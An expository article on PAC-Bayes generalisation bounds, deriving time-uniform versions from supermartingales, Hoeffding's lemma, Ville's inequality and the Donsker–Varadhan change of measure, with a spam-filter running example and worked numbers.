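# PAC-Bayes bounds from supermartingales and Ville's inequality

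## What does a PAC-Bayes bound say, and what must its proof control?

A PAC-Bayes bound is an inequality from statistical learning theory, which studies when a predictor fitted to past data will do well on new data. It limits how far a randomised predictor's true error can exceed its error on the data, and it covers every way of choosing that predictor after seeing the data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the guarantee holds with high probability and up to a stated margin. "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions whose names, prior and posterior, come from Bayesian statistics.

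Most of these bounds hold at a single sample size, which the analyst must choose in advance. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (Chugg, Wang and Ramdas, 2023) showed that many of them can hold at all sample sizes at once. The proof uses supermartingales, random processes that do not grow on average, and Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that such a process ever becomes large. The older, fixed-sample statement is the easiest place to see what this proof has to achieve.

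### Loss, risk and the two distributions

A spam filter serves as the example. An observation Z is an e-mail with its correct label, and observations are drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A hypothesis h is a filtering rule, such as "flag every message that contains the word lottery". The hypothesis class is the set of all rules under study, which here has 148 rules, one for each word on a list. The loss ℓ(h, Z) is 1 if the rule mislabels the message and 0 otherwise, though any loss between 0 and 1 would work.

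The risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a new message. It depends on the unknown distribution, so nobody can compute it. What one can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the first t observations:

R̂_t(h) = (ℓ(h, Z_1) + … + ℓ(h, Z_t)) / t

We write n for a sample size fixed in advance. The difference R(h) − R̂_n(h) is the risk gap, and a large positive gap means that the rule h looked better on the training data than it is.

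The prior π is a probability distribution over the class that the analyst fixes before seeing the data used in the bound. The posterior ρ is any distribution over the class, chosen with those data in full view. To filter mail with ρ, one draws a rule from ρ afresh for each message and applies it. The expected loss of this randomised filter is E_ρ[R], the average of R(h) when h comes from ρ. (Letting the rules vote, with weights given by ρ, produces a different predictor, whose risk needs a further argument.)

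The names "prior" and "posterior" go back to the computer scientist David McAllester, who, according to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), noticed that a distribution of preferences over hypotheses resembles a Bayesian prior. The resemblance is loose, because a Bayesian posterior follows from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule, whereas ρ may be the output of any procedure. The prior also doesn't have to be anyone's belief, and McAllester's *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (2003) stresses that the guarantee does not depend on the truth of the prior. A badly chosen prior makes the bound large but doesn't invalidate it.

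How large depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under ρ of the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

KL(ρ‖π) = E_ρ[log(dρ/dπ)]

Logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when ρ equals π, positive otherwise, and infinite if ρ puts mass where π has none. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, treats it as a measure of how much selection has taken place. With a uniform prior on the 148 rules, a posterior that puts all its weight on one rule has divergence log 148, almost exactly 5 nats. A posterior that spreads its weight evenly over ten rules has divergence log 14.8, about 2.7 nats, because less selection has taken place.

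In a class with continuous parameters, a single rule usually has prior probability zero, so a predictor that always uses that rule has infinite divergence from the prior. This is one reason the theory uses randomised predictors, for which the divergence measures how far a distribution over rules has moved from the prior. Shifting the centre of a Gaussian by a distance d without changing its standard deviation σ gives a divergence of d²/(2σ²) (Alquier, 2021, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*). A divergence of five nats therefore corresponds to a shift of about 3.2 standard deviations.

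### Hoeffding's bound, and a filter that defeats it

Suppose first that the analyst picks one rule h before looking at any mail. Its losses on the sample are then independent numbers in [0, 1] with mean R(h), and Hoeffding's inequality applies. Alquier derives the bound from an exponential. For any λ > 0,

E[exp(λn(R(h) − R̂_n(h)))] ≤ exp(λ²n/8).

Markov's inequality (a nonnegative random variable reaches c times its mean with probability at most 1/c) then shows that the gap exceeds s with probability at most exp(λ²n/8 − λns). The best choice of λ is 4s, which leaves exp(−2ns²). Setting this equal to δ, the failure probability that the analyst will accept, and solving for s gives the usual form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

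R(h) ≤ R̂_n(h) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

For δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the margin is 0.039. If a rule chosen in advance mislabels 10% of the 1,000 messages, the upper bound on its risk is 13.9%.

Hoeffding's bound can fail when the rule depends on the data. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a naive filter that memorises every message a user has marked as spam and flags only messages that match one of them. The filter classifies every training message correctly, so its empirical risk is zero. If half of all mail is spam and no message ever occurs twice, it flags no new mail and misses all the spam, so its risk is one half. Hoeffding's formula would give an upper bound of 0.039 on that risk, which would be wrong on every sample instead of the nominal one in twenty.

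Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to the memorising filter because it requires a rule fixed before the sample is drawn. It holds for each possible list of memorised messages, taken as a rule fixed in advance, but the rule that the procedure picks, ĥ, changes with the sample. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, points out that R(ĥ) is then not the expectation of R̂_n(ĥ), and that R̂_n(ĥ) is no longer an average of independent terms. Seldin explains the failure by swapping a training message with a future one, which leaves a rule fixed in advance unchanged but produces a different memorising filter.

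The problem also arises when the set of possible inputs is finite. In Seldin's example, a learner must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the learner sees a sample of size n, and the hypothesis class contains all 2²ⁿ ways of assigning "even" and "odd" to the IDs. Some assignment fits the sample perfectly, but at least half the students remain unseen. The learner can only guess for those students, so its expected risk is at least one quarter.

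So a valid bound for rules chosen from the data must allow a very wide margin for the memorising filter. To be useful, it should still allow a narrow margin for someone who only picked the best of 148 words.

### Catoni's bound and the order of its quantifiers

The statistician Olivier Catoni found a bound that does both. In the notation of Alquier and of Chugg and colleagues, apart from the letters for hypothesis and prior, it runs as follows. For every prior π, every δ between 0 and 1, every sample size n and every λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors ρ at once,

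E_ρ[R − R̂_n] ≤ λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/λ.

The phrase "for all posteriors ρ" comes after "with probability at least 1 − δ", so the same set of unlucky samples, of total probability at most δ, applies to every ρ. On any other sample, the inequality holds for all distributions over the class. An analyst may therefore try a thousand training procedures, compute the right-hand side for each result and keep the smallest, with no further correction.

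The theorem would be far weaker if the order of its quantifiers were reversed. If we fix ρ before seeing the data, the averages E_ρ[ℓ(h, Z_i)] are independent numbers in [0, 1], so Hoeffding's bound already covers them, with a margin of 0.039 and no KL term. The PAC-Bayes bound includes the KL term because it lets us choose ρ after seeing the data.

The quantities π, δ, n and λ come before "with probability" in the theorem, so the analyst must choose all four before seeing the data. If the analyst could set π equal to ρ after training, the divergence would be zero and the false guarantee for the memorising filter would return. The value of λ that minimises the right-hand side depends on KL(ρ‖π), and hence on the data, so the theorem as stated does not permit that choice. The sample size n must be the one the analyst planned to use, whatever the data looked like along the way.

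Sources scale λ differently. In the display above λ multiplies the average gap inside the exponential, so its useful values grow with the sample size. From here on λ multiplies the gap of each single observation, as it did in the derivation of Hoeffding's bound, and the inequality becomes

E_ρ[R − R̂_n] ≤ λ/8 + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/(λn).

To get from this λ to the one in Alquier's tutorial, multiply by n.

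One numerical case will recur throughout: losses in [0, 1], δ = 0.05, a divergence of 5 nats and n = 1,000. Here log(1/δ) is about 3.0, so the numerator is about 8.0. The first term of the bound grows with λ and the second shrinks, and their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

λ = √(8(KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/n) ≈ 0.253.

Each term is then about 0.032, and the total slack is about 0.063. The slack equals √((KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/(2n)), which becomes Hoeffding's margin when the divergence is zero. A randomised filter with an average empirical risk of 0.10 would have a risk of at most 0.163, compared with 0.139 for a rule fixed in advance. These figures assume the analyst expected a divergence of about 5 nats and set λ accordingly.

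The memorising filter has a risk gap of 0.5 on every sample, so the inequality can hold only if the filter's divergence from the prior is large. Putting λ = 2 into the bound shows that, whatever the prior, this divergence must be at least 497 nats on at least 95% of samples. In Seldin's birthday example with n = 1,000 and a uniform prior, any single assignment has a divergence of 2,000 · log 2, or about 1,386 nats. The smallest slack is then 0.83, which is above the true gap but too large to be useful in practice.

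### Where the theory came from

PAC-Bayes grew from a result in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997). As Shawe-Taylor later described it in *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, the result bounded the error using the volume of a sphere that fits inside the version space, the set of hypotheses that make no mistakes on the training data. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999), which began as a conference paper in 1998, removed the geometry and allowed an arbitrary prior on an arbitrary hypothesis space. For randomised predictors, however, the posterior had to be the prior restricted to a subset of hypotheses and rescaled. A second conference paper, in 1999, extended the guarantee to all posteriors. In McAllester's 2003 journal version, the slack is √((KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) + log n + 2)/(2n − 1)), which is 0.092 in the running case. This form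 has no λ to choose, but it has the extra log n. Catoni's work from 2003 to 2007 introduced the free parameter λ and much of the language of statistical mechanics, where λ corresponds to an inverse temperature.

### What a proof has to control

Hoeffding's argument covers one hypothesis at one sample size. A proof of Catoni's bound must show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for every posterior simultaneously. If the hypothesis class is a continuum, the proof cannot do this by adding up a separate failure probability for each hypothesis.

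Catoni's statement does not address a similar problem with the sample size. Suppose an analyst computes the bound at 1,000 messages, finds it disappointing, collects 500 more and computes it again. Each calculation has a 5% chance of failure, so the chance that at least one fails can be higher. If the analyst continues until the figure looks good, the sample size depends on the data, much as the choice of the memorising filter did. Chugg and colleagues warn that a fixed-sample bound is invalid when used this way. A guarantee that stays valid under such monitoring needs one event of probability at least 1 − δ on which the inequality holds at every sample size t and for every posterior, even if the analyst changes the posterior with each new message.

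## How does the risk gap of one hypothesis become a supermartingale?

The sample-size problem arises even with a single hypothesis, so the proof starts with one. Let h be a spam rule fixed before any mail arrives, and let ℓ_i = ℓ(h, Z_i) be its loss on the i-th message. The aim is an inequality for the risk gap of h that holds at all sample sizes, based on a process that later steps can average over the prior.

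### The summed gap is a fair game

A filtration is a growing record of what the analyst knows after each observation. We write F_t for the record after t messages and E[X | F_t] for the expected value of X given that record. Consider a sequence of random numbers X_0, X_1, X_2, … in which the record F_t fixes the value of X_t. The sequence is a martingale if its expected next value, given the past, equals its current value:

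E[X_t | F_{t−1}] = X_{t−1}.

With "≤" in place of "=", the sequence is a supermartingale, which stays level or decreases on average. With "≥", it is a submartingale.

The natural process to study is the summed gap,

S_t = (R(h) − ℓ_1) + … + (R(h) − ℓ_t) = t(R(h) − R̂_t(h)).

Each new term has mean zero given the past, so S_t is a martingale, but that alone doesn't keep it small. If a rule has risk 0.5, each message moves S_t up or down by one half with equal probability. Such a walk eventually reaches every level with probability 1, though it may first fall far below zero. To keep a martingale below a threshold with high probability, we need a lower bound on its values, and as Chugg and colleagues note, the summed gap can be negative.

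The exponential exp(λS_t) is always positive, so it satisfies the nonnegativity condition in Ville's inequality. But its mean tends to grow, because the exponential function is convex and a rise in S_t adds more than an equal fall takes away. Suppose that h has a 0–1 loss with mean 0.3, and let λ = 0.25, close to the 0.253 of the running case. A correct classification, which has probability 0.7, multiplies the exponential by e^0.075 ≈ 1.078. A mistake multiplies it by e^−0.175 ≈ 0.839. The average factor is about 1.0064, which compounds to a mean of roughly 560 after 1,000 messages.

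The cure is to subtract something in the exponent at every step, and this something is the compensator. For losses in [0, 1] it can be λ²/8 per observation, which gives the process at the centre of the proof:

M_t(h) = exp(λ[(R(h) − ℓ_1) + … + (R(h) − ℓ_t)] − λ²t/8), with M_0(h) = 1.

In the example, the compensator divides each factor by e^(λ²/8) ≈ 1.0078. This lowers the average factor from 1.0064 to just under 0.999, so the process now shrinks on average.

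### Hoeffding's lemma supplies the compensator

Hoeffding's lemma shows that λ²/8 is enough for every loss, not just for the example with a mean of 0.3. The lemma gives E[e^(λX)] ≤ e^(λ²/8) for any random variable X that has mean zero and always lies in an interval of length 1. The variable R(h) − ℓ_t meets both conditions, since it has mean zero and lies between R(h) − 1 and R(h). The proof here adapts the one in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) to losses.

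Write r for the mean of the loss ℓ. Because the exponential is convex, the curve e^(−λx) lies below the straight line that joins its values at x = 0 and x = 1. So e^(−λℓ) ≤ 1 − ℓ + ℓe^(−λ), and taking averages gives

E[e^(−λℓ)] ≤ 1 − r + re^(−λ).

A 0–1 loss sits at the two ends of the line and gives equality. Among all losses with mean r, it therefore has the largest exponential mean, so the spam filter is already the worst case. Multiplying by e^(λr) and taking logarithms leaves a function of one variable to control:

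g(λ) = λr + log(1 − r + re^(−λ)).

Both g and its first derivative are zero at λ = 0. The second derivative is q(1 − q), where q = re^(−λ)/(1 − r + re^(−λ)) is between 0 and 1, so q(1 − q) is at most 1/4. Taylor's theorem then gives g(λ) ≤ λ²/8, which is the lemma.

The variance of a 0–1 variable with mean q is q(1 − q), which equals 1/4 when q = 1/2. The compensator is therefore large enough for a rule that errs half the time, but larger than necessary for a more accurate one.

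We can now check the supermartingale property line by line.

E[M_t(h) | F_{t−1}]

= E[M_{t−1}(h) · exp(λ(R(h) − ℓ_t) − λ²/8) | F_{t−1}]

= M_{t−1}(h) · exp(−λ²/8) · E[exp(λ(R(h) − ℓ_t)) | F_{t−1}]

≤ M_{t−1}(h) · exp(−λ²/8) · exp(λ²/8)

= M_{t−1}(h).

The first equality separates the newest factor from the rest. The second takes M_{t−1}(h) and the compensator outside the expectation, because the record F_{t−1} determines them. The inequality follows from Hoeffding's lemma, applied to the next loss given the past.

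### What the check needs from the data

The check uses only that the next loss lies in [0, 1] and that its mean, given the past, is R(h), so the messages need not be independent. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy the condition on the mean, but so do some dependent sequences.

Chugg and colleagues go further and let the mean itself change. Let μ_i(h) = E[ℓ_i | F_{i−1}] be the expected loss on message i given everything before it, and put μ_i(h) in place of R(h) in the i-th term of the sum. The same check goes through. What changes is the meaning of "risk", which becomes an average of conditional means:

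R_t(h) = (μ_1(h) + … + μ_t(h)) / t.

For independent messages from one distribution, R_t(h) is the ordinary risk R(h). If spammers reword their messages in response to the filter, R_t(h) is the average difficulty of the mail so far, which need not predict the difficulty of tomorrow's mail. Chugg and colleagues warn that there is "no free lunch", since the inequality can hold but be uninformative when the data are badly behaved.

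The multiplier λ may change too, provided that it is predictable, meaning that the observations before message i determine λ_i. The process becomes

exp(λ_1(μ_1(h) − ℓ_1) + … + λ_t(μ_t(h) − ℓ_t) − (λ_1² + … + λ_t²)/8),

and the check survives because F_{t−1} fixes λ_t before the next loss arrives. Without predictability it collapses. In the example with mean 0.3, suppose an analyst sees each loss first, then sets λ = 0.25 after a correct classification and λ = 0 after a mistake. The average factor is 0.7 × 1.0695 + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 1.049, and the process explodes.

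When λ varies, the sum weights each message's gap by λ_i, so if the conditional means change, the result applies to a weighted average of them. If they all equal R(h), dividing by the sum of the λ_i gives a bound on R(h) itself.

### The general pattern: sub-ψ processes

Many other concentration inequalities rest on the same construction, and Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*, put it into one definition. Let S_t be the process to control and V_t a nonnegative process that measures accumulated variance, with both starting at zero. Let ψ be a function defined on an interval [0, λ_max). Then S_t is sub-ψ with variance process V_t if, for every λ in that interval, there is a supermartingale L_t(λ) with starting value at most 1 such that

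exp(λS_t − ψ(λ)V_t) ≤ L_t(λ) at every t.

For the summed gap, ψ(λ) = λ²/8, V_t = t, and L_t(λ) is M_t(h) itself. Howard and colleagues call V_t "intrinsic time". Here it increases by 1 with each message, whatever the message contains, while other choices of ψ and V_t let it grow slowly when the losses vary little. Their full definition also allows L_t(λ) to start above 1, and this starting value multiplies the final probability bound. They need that, and the "≤", for random matrices, because the exponential of a matrix's largest eigenvalue need not be a supermartingale but is bounded above by a supermartingale that starts at the matrix's dimension.

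Their coin-flipping example shows the drawback of the simple compensator λ²/8, which is only an upper bound on the logarithm of the exponential mean. For independent 0–1 variables, one can subtract the exact logarithm instead, and the process becomes a martingale, with no downward drift. But the exact value depends on the unknown mean, here R(h). With λ²/8, R(h) enters M_t(h) only through the gap, so an upper bound on M_t(h) directly gives an upper bound on R(h).

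### Ville's inequality

The upper limit comes from a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. It is often named after Joseph Doob, although Howard and colleagues point out that Doob acknowledged Ville's priority.

Ville's inequality: if M_0, M_1, M_2, … is a nonnegative supermartingale with E[M_0] ≤ 1, then for every δ between 0 and 1,

P(M_t ≥ 1/δ for some t) ≤ δ.

The proof freezes the process the first time it gets too large. Let τ be the first t at which M_t ≥ 1/δ, with τ = ∞ if that never happens. This is a stopping time, because the record up to t is enough to tell whether the process has crossed. Now pick any finite n and look at the frozen value, M_min(τ,n). De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, write it as the starting value plus the steps that the process takes before it freezes:

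M_min(τ,n) = M_0 + Σ_{t=1}^{n} (M_t − M_{t−1}) · 1{τ ≥ t}.

The indicator 1{τ ≥ t} is 1 if there was no crossing before time t and 0 otherwise, so F_{t−1} determines it. Given F_{t−1}, the frozen value either changes at time t by M_t − M_{t−1}, which has conditional mean at most zero, or stays the same. Its mean is therefore at most E[M_0], which is at most 1.

On paths that cross by time n, the frozen value is at least 1/δ. On all other paths it is at least 0. Hence

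1 ≥ E[M_min(τ,n)] ≥ (1/δ) · P(τ ≤ n),

and so P(τ ≤ n) ≤ δ. This holds for every n, with the same δ. As n grows, the events "τ ≤ n" grow towards the event that the process ever crosses, whose probability is then also at most δ.

Markov's inequality bounds the probability that M_t ≥ 1/δ by δ for each fixed t, while Ville's inequality gives the same bound on the probability that this happens for some t. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) explains that a union bound over an unlimited number of inspections is uninformative. Even with 1,000 inspections and δ = 0.05, Markov's bounds add up to 50, and bringing the sum down to 0.05 would require raising the threshold from 20 to 20,000. Ville's inequality keeps the threshold at 20 because its proof applies Markov's inequality only once, to the frozen value.

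Ville's inequality requires a single supermartingale that runs through time. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* (2026) warns against applying it to variables that are valid only separately at each time. Suppose that each day brings an independent variable that equals 20 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Each variable has mean 1, so Markov's inequality bounds the chance of a 20 on any given day by 5%, but the chance of seeing one within two weeks is 51%. An analyst can make a similar mistake by re-tuning one λ for the whole sum at every sample size. Each resulting variable has mean at most 1, but the sequence need not be a supermartingale. Predictable changes of λ are safe because each past factor keeps the λ it had.

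### A gambler's wealth

De la Peña and colleagues describe a nonnegative supermartingale as the wealth of a gambler in an unfavourable game. In the example with mean 0.3, the gambler starts with one dollar and in effect bets that the rule's loss on the next message will be below its risk. A correct classification multiplies the wealth by 1.0695 and a mistake multiplies it by 0.833. On average, the gambler loses about 0.15% of their wealth per round.

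In this game, nonnegativity means that the gambler can't borrow, and a predictable λ_t is a stake that the gambler sets before seeing the outcome, using any information from the past. Freezing the process at τ means that the gambler stops playing on reaching at least $20. The proof shows that this policy can't raise the expected wealth above the initial $1, so it succeeds with probability at most 1/20. Much of the recent literature on sequential testing treats large wealth as evidence against the assumption that made the game unfavourable, and some PAC-Bayes bounds start directly from bets of this kind.

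### One hypothesis at every sample size

Applying Ville's inequality to M_t(h) now takes two lines. With probability at least 1 − δ, M_t(h) stays below 1/δ at every t. Taking logarithms gives λt(R(h) − R̂_t(h)) − λ²t/8 ≤ log(1/δ), and dividing by λt gives, for all t ≥ 1 at once,

R(h) ≤ R̂_t(h) + λ/8 + log(1/δ)/(λt).

This is Catoni's bound with the KL divergence set to zero and the sample size moved inside the probability statement. With λ = √(8 log(1/δ)/1,000) ≈ 0.155, its margin at t = 1,000 is 0.039, the same as Hoeffding's at n = 1,000. The bound also holds at every other sample size, though with a wider margin than a fixed-sample bound planned for that size. The margin is 0.058 against 0.055 at t = 500, and 0.029 against 0.027 at t = 2,000. The difference grows further from the planned size of 1,000, and at t = 100 the margin is 0.213 against 0.122.

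Howard and colleagues explain this geometrically. The bound fails if the summed gap S_t ever crosses a straight line, which here starts at about 19.4 and rises by 0.0194 per message. Hoeffding's inequality, applied separately at each t, gives a curve proportional to √t. The line touches that curve at t = 1,000 and lies above it everywhere else. Each λ gives a different tangent line, and the curve is the lower envelope of these lines. For any one line, S_t stays below it at all times with probability 1 − δ, but this guarantee does not hold for the whole curve.

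### When Ville's inequality is tight

*A generalisation of Ville's inequality to monotonic lower bounds and thresholds* (Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy, 2026) shows that the classic inequality can't be improved without further assumptions. In the worst case, the process makes "a single all-or-nothing attempt": it goes to 1/δ with probability δ, goes to 0 otherwise, and never moves again. Markov's inequality is exact for the same gamble, which explains how Ville's inequality can cover all times with the same bound that Markov's gives for one time, since a process that reaches 0 stays there.

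Their main theorem covers processes whose floor (lower bound) falls over time. Each time the floor falls, the worst-case process can drop further and then has another chance to cross the threshold. The probability that it ever crosses therefore accumulates, just as the probability of at least one false positive grows when one runs many tests. If the floor falls without limit and the threshold grows no faster, the bound on the crossing probability rises to 1 and becomes uninformative. This happens for the summed gap S_t with a constant threshold, because its floor falls in proportion to t.

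M_t(h) has a floor at zero, but it moves in small steps and is nothing like an all-or-nothing gamble. How much does Ville's inequality waste on it? De la Peña and colleagues answer such questions with an exact identity. Write b for the threshold 1/δ. For a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, and any horizon n,

1 = b · P(τ ≤ n) + overshoot + decrease + remainder.

The overshoot is the average amount by which the process exceeds b when it crosses, counting zero for paths that don't cross. The decrease is the total average amount the process loses before crossing, which is zero for a martingale. The remainder is the average value at time n, counting zero for paths that have crossed. All three are nonnegative, and Ville's inequality is exact only when all three are zero. For example, a process that starts at 1 and repeatedly doubles or drops to zero with equal probability has a 1/4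 chance of ever reaching 3, below Ville's bound of 1/3, because it jumps from 2 to 4. If it doubles with probability only 1/4, its chance of reaching 4 is 1/16, below Ville's bound of 1/4, and the decrease accounts for the whole difference.

Overshoot is minor for M_t(h), since no single step raises the process by more than 7% when λ = 0.25 and the risk is 0.3. The decrease matters much more. For independent 0–1 losses, a two-sided estimate from Howard and colleagues gives the size of its effect. With the same λ and δ = 0.05, M_t(h) reaches 20 exactly when S_t reaches the line 12.0 + t/32. For each risk there is a number θ that makes exp(θ(S_t − t/32)) a martingale. Ville's inequality then bounds the crossing probability from above. The same martingale also gives a lower bound, because S_t can pass the line by at most one step.

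| Risk R(h) | Mean of M_t(h) at t = 1,000 | Chance that M_t(h) ever reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 4.4% to 5.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 2.2% to 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | about 0.003% |

The nominal 5% failure probability is nearly exact for a rule that errs half the time. When a rule's risk is 0.1, the true failure probability is more than a thousand times smaller, so the bound is much wider than necessary.

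When the distribution of the data is known, lowering the threshold can remove some of this slack. De la Peña and colleagues do this for a test on exponential waiting times, where a threshold of 16 gives an error rate of exactly 5%, compared with 4% for the standard threshold of 20. This helps little here, because the analyst doesn't know R(h) and the threshold has to work for a risk of 0.5 as well as for 0.1. The slack at low risk comes from using a compensator sized for a fair coin, and choosing one that adapts to the variance of the losses reduces it.

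## How does one inequality come to cover every posterior?

Ville's inequality has so far covered one rule, chosen before any mail arrives. An analyst who chooses after reading the mail needs the same guarantee for the whole class. Each of the 148 word rules has its own process M_t(h), and a class with continuous parameters has uncountably many. The proof combines these processes into a single one by averaging them under the prior. If a weighted average of nonnegative numbers is small, no number with substantial weight can be very large.

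### The proof in five steps

Fix λ > 0, the failure probability δ and the prior π before seeing any data. For every hypothesis h, the process

M_t(h) = exp(λt(R(h) − R̂_t(h)) − λ²t/8)

is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1.

1. Average over the prior. Let M̄_t = E_π[M_t(h)]. For the 148 rules with a uniform prior, this is the sum of the 148 values divided by 148. The average runs over hypotheses only, so M̄_t is still a random number that depends on the first t messages. Nobody can compute it, because it contains the unknown risks, but the proof needs only its behaviour over time.

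2. Check that the average is a supermartingale. It is nonnegative, and it starts at M̄_0 = 1. For the remaining condition,

   E[M̄_t | F_{t−1}] = E_π[ E[M_t(h) | F_{t−1}] ] ≤ E_π[M_{t−1}(h)] = M̄_{t−1}.

The first equality swaps the order of two averages, one over the next message and one over hypotheses. Tonelli's theorem allows this for any nonnegative measurable function. For a finite class, the swap follows from the fact that the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The inequality holds because each M_t(h) is a supermartingale.

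3. Apply Ville's inequality once, to M̄_t. With probability at least 1 − δ, M̄_t stays below 1/δ at every t. No posterior has entered the argument yet.

4. Take logarithms and change the measure. The Donsker–Varadhan formula, proved below, implies that E_ρ[f] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + log E_π[e^f] for every function f and every distribution ρ. With f(h) = log M_t(h), this becomes

   λt E_ρ[R − R̂_t] − λ²t/8 ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + log M̄_t.

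5. Read off the bound. On the event from step 3, log M̄_t is below log(1/δ). Dividing by λt gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t ≥ 1 and all posteriors ρ at once,

   E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R̂_t] + λ/8 + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/(λt).

At t = 1,000 this coincides with Catoni's fixed-sample bound, so the slack in the running case is still 0.063.

The gambler from Ville's inequality helps explain why one process is enough. Suppose the analyst divides a dollar equally among 148 gamblers, each of whom bets on a different rule. Their combined wealth is M̄_t, which reaches $20 with probability at most 5%. While the pool holds less than $20, each gambler also holds less than $20, and so has multiplied their initial 1/148 of a dollar by less than 2,960. A posterior that puts all its weight on one rule therefore has a threshold of 2,960 instead of 20, whichever rule the data favoured. The logarithm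 of 2,960 is about 8.0, which is the numerator in the running case, with 5 nats from the divergence and 3.0 from log(1/δ).

### The change of measure

The Donsker–Varadhan formula says that, for any function f on the hypothesis class for which E_π[e^f] is finite,

log E_π[e^f] = max over ρ of { E_ρ[f] − KL(ρ‖π) }.

For a finite class the proof is short. Assume that every hypothesis has positive prior probability, and take any distribution ρ. Drop the hypotheses with ρ(h) = 0, which can only make the sum smaller, then multiply and divide by ρ(h):

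E_π[e^f] = Σ π(h) e^{f(h)} ≥ Σ ρ(h) · (π(h)/ρ(h)) · e^{f(h)}.

The right-hand side is an average under ρ. Since the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Hence

log E_π[e^f] ≥ Σ ρ(h) [f(h) − log(ρ(h)/π(h))] = E_ρ[f] − KL(ρ‖π).

Jensen's inequality holds with equality when the quantity inside the average is the same for every h, which happens when ρ(h) is proportional to π(h)e^{f(h)}. This distribution therefore attains the maximum. We call it the Gibbs distribution for f and write it as ρ*. On a general space, densities replace the ratios.

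The formula is a deterministic relation between two distributions and a function, so it holds on every sample. This is why ρ can depend on the data in any way.

Balsubramani (2026), in *Information on trajectories*, writes the formula as an equality that holds for every ρ, with the loss from Jensen's inequality as an explicit term. In the notation used here,

log E_π[e^f] = E_ρ[f] − KL(ρ‖π) + KL(ρ‖ρ*).

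Inserting f = log M_t(h) gives an exact account of the PAC-Bayes proof:

λt E_ρ[R − R̂_t] − λ²t/8 = KL(ρ‖π) + log M̄_t − KL(ρ‖ρ*_t).

The bound differs from this in that Ville's inequality replaces log M̄_t with its upper bound log(1/δ), and the change of measure drops KL(ρ‖ρ*_t), the divergence of the chosen posterior from the Gibbs distribution. In Balsubramani's example, where the Gibbs distribution is the Bayesian posterior, the dropped term stays at zero if ρ is that posterior, grows over time if ρ stays close to the prior, and shrinks for a greedy ρ as the Gibbs distribution concentrates.

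Balsubramani's broader aim is to apply the same formula to whole trajectories of data instead of hypotheses. A nonnegative martingale with mean 1 reweights the law of the data into a second law. The logarithm of a crossing probability is then minus the KL divergence between the original law and the law conditioned on the crossing. Ville's inequality and the PAC-Bayes bound both follow from this identity, which also gives a closed form for the slack in each. However, an analyst can't use the identity to sharpen the bound above, because ρ*_t depends on the unknown risks.

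### Which posterior should the analyst choose?

The Gibbs distribution in the proof has weights proportional to π(h) exp(λt(R(h) − R̂_t(h))). Relative to π, it gives the most weight to the rules whose empirical risk is furthest below their true risk. It is the worst-case posterior in the sense that the change-of-measure inequality holds with equality for it.

The posterior that minimises the bound is a different Gibbs distribution. On the right-hand side of the bound, only E_ρ[R̂_t] + KL(ρ‖π)/(λt) depends on ρ. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula with f = −λtR̂_t shows that the minimiser is

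ρ̂_t(h) ∝ π(h) exp(−λtR̂_t(h)).

The term "Gibbs posterior" usually refers to this distribution, which the analyst can compute, at least in a class of moderate size. For a 0–1 loss, tR̂_t(h) is the number of mistakes that h has made. With λ = 0.253, each mistake multiplies a rule's weight by 0.78, so ten extra mistakes in 1,000 messages reduce the weight to 8% of what it would otherwise be. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and λ = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule.

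The Gibbs posterior also gives a tighter bound when several rules tie for the fewest mistakes. Suppose ten of the 148 rules each make 100 mistakes in 1,000 messages and the other rules make far more. Choosing one of the ten gives a divergence of 5 nats and a slack of 0.063. The Gibbs posterior spreads its weight over all ten, which lowers the divergence to 2.7 nats and the slack to 0.054, with the same empirical risk.

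If every rule has the same risk, the factor exp(λtR(h)) cancels and the two Gibbs distributions coincide. The rules' empirical risks then differ only by chance, and an analyst who uses the Gibbs posterior built from the empirical risk picks exactly the posterior at which the change of measure is tight.

### Posteriors that change with time

Chugg, Wang and Ramdas prove the result for general processes. Suppose that for every h, exp(P_t(h)) is a supermartingale whose initial mean is at most 1. Then for any prior fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t and all ρ,

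E_ρ[P_t(h)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ).

The five steps prove this once P_t(h) replaces log M_t(h). If the multiplier λ_i is predictable and the conditional means μ_i(h) vary, for example, the theorem gives

Σ λ_i E_ρ[μ_i(h) − ℓ_i(h)] ≤ Σ λ_i²/8 + KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ),

with both sums running from i = 1 to t. Chugg and colleagues list the change of measure before Ville's inequality, but the order makes no difference, since the change of measure holds on every sample. Their theorem also covers reverse submartingales, a related kind of process that runs backwards through the data.

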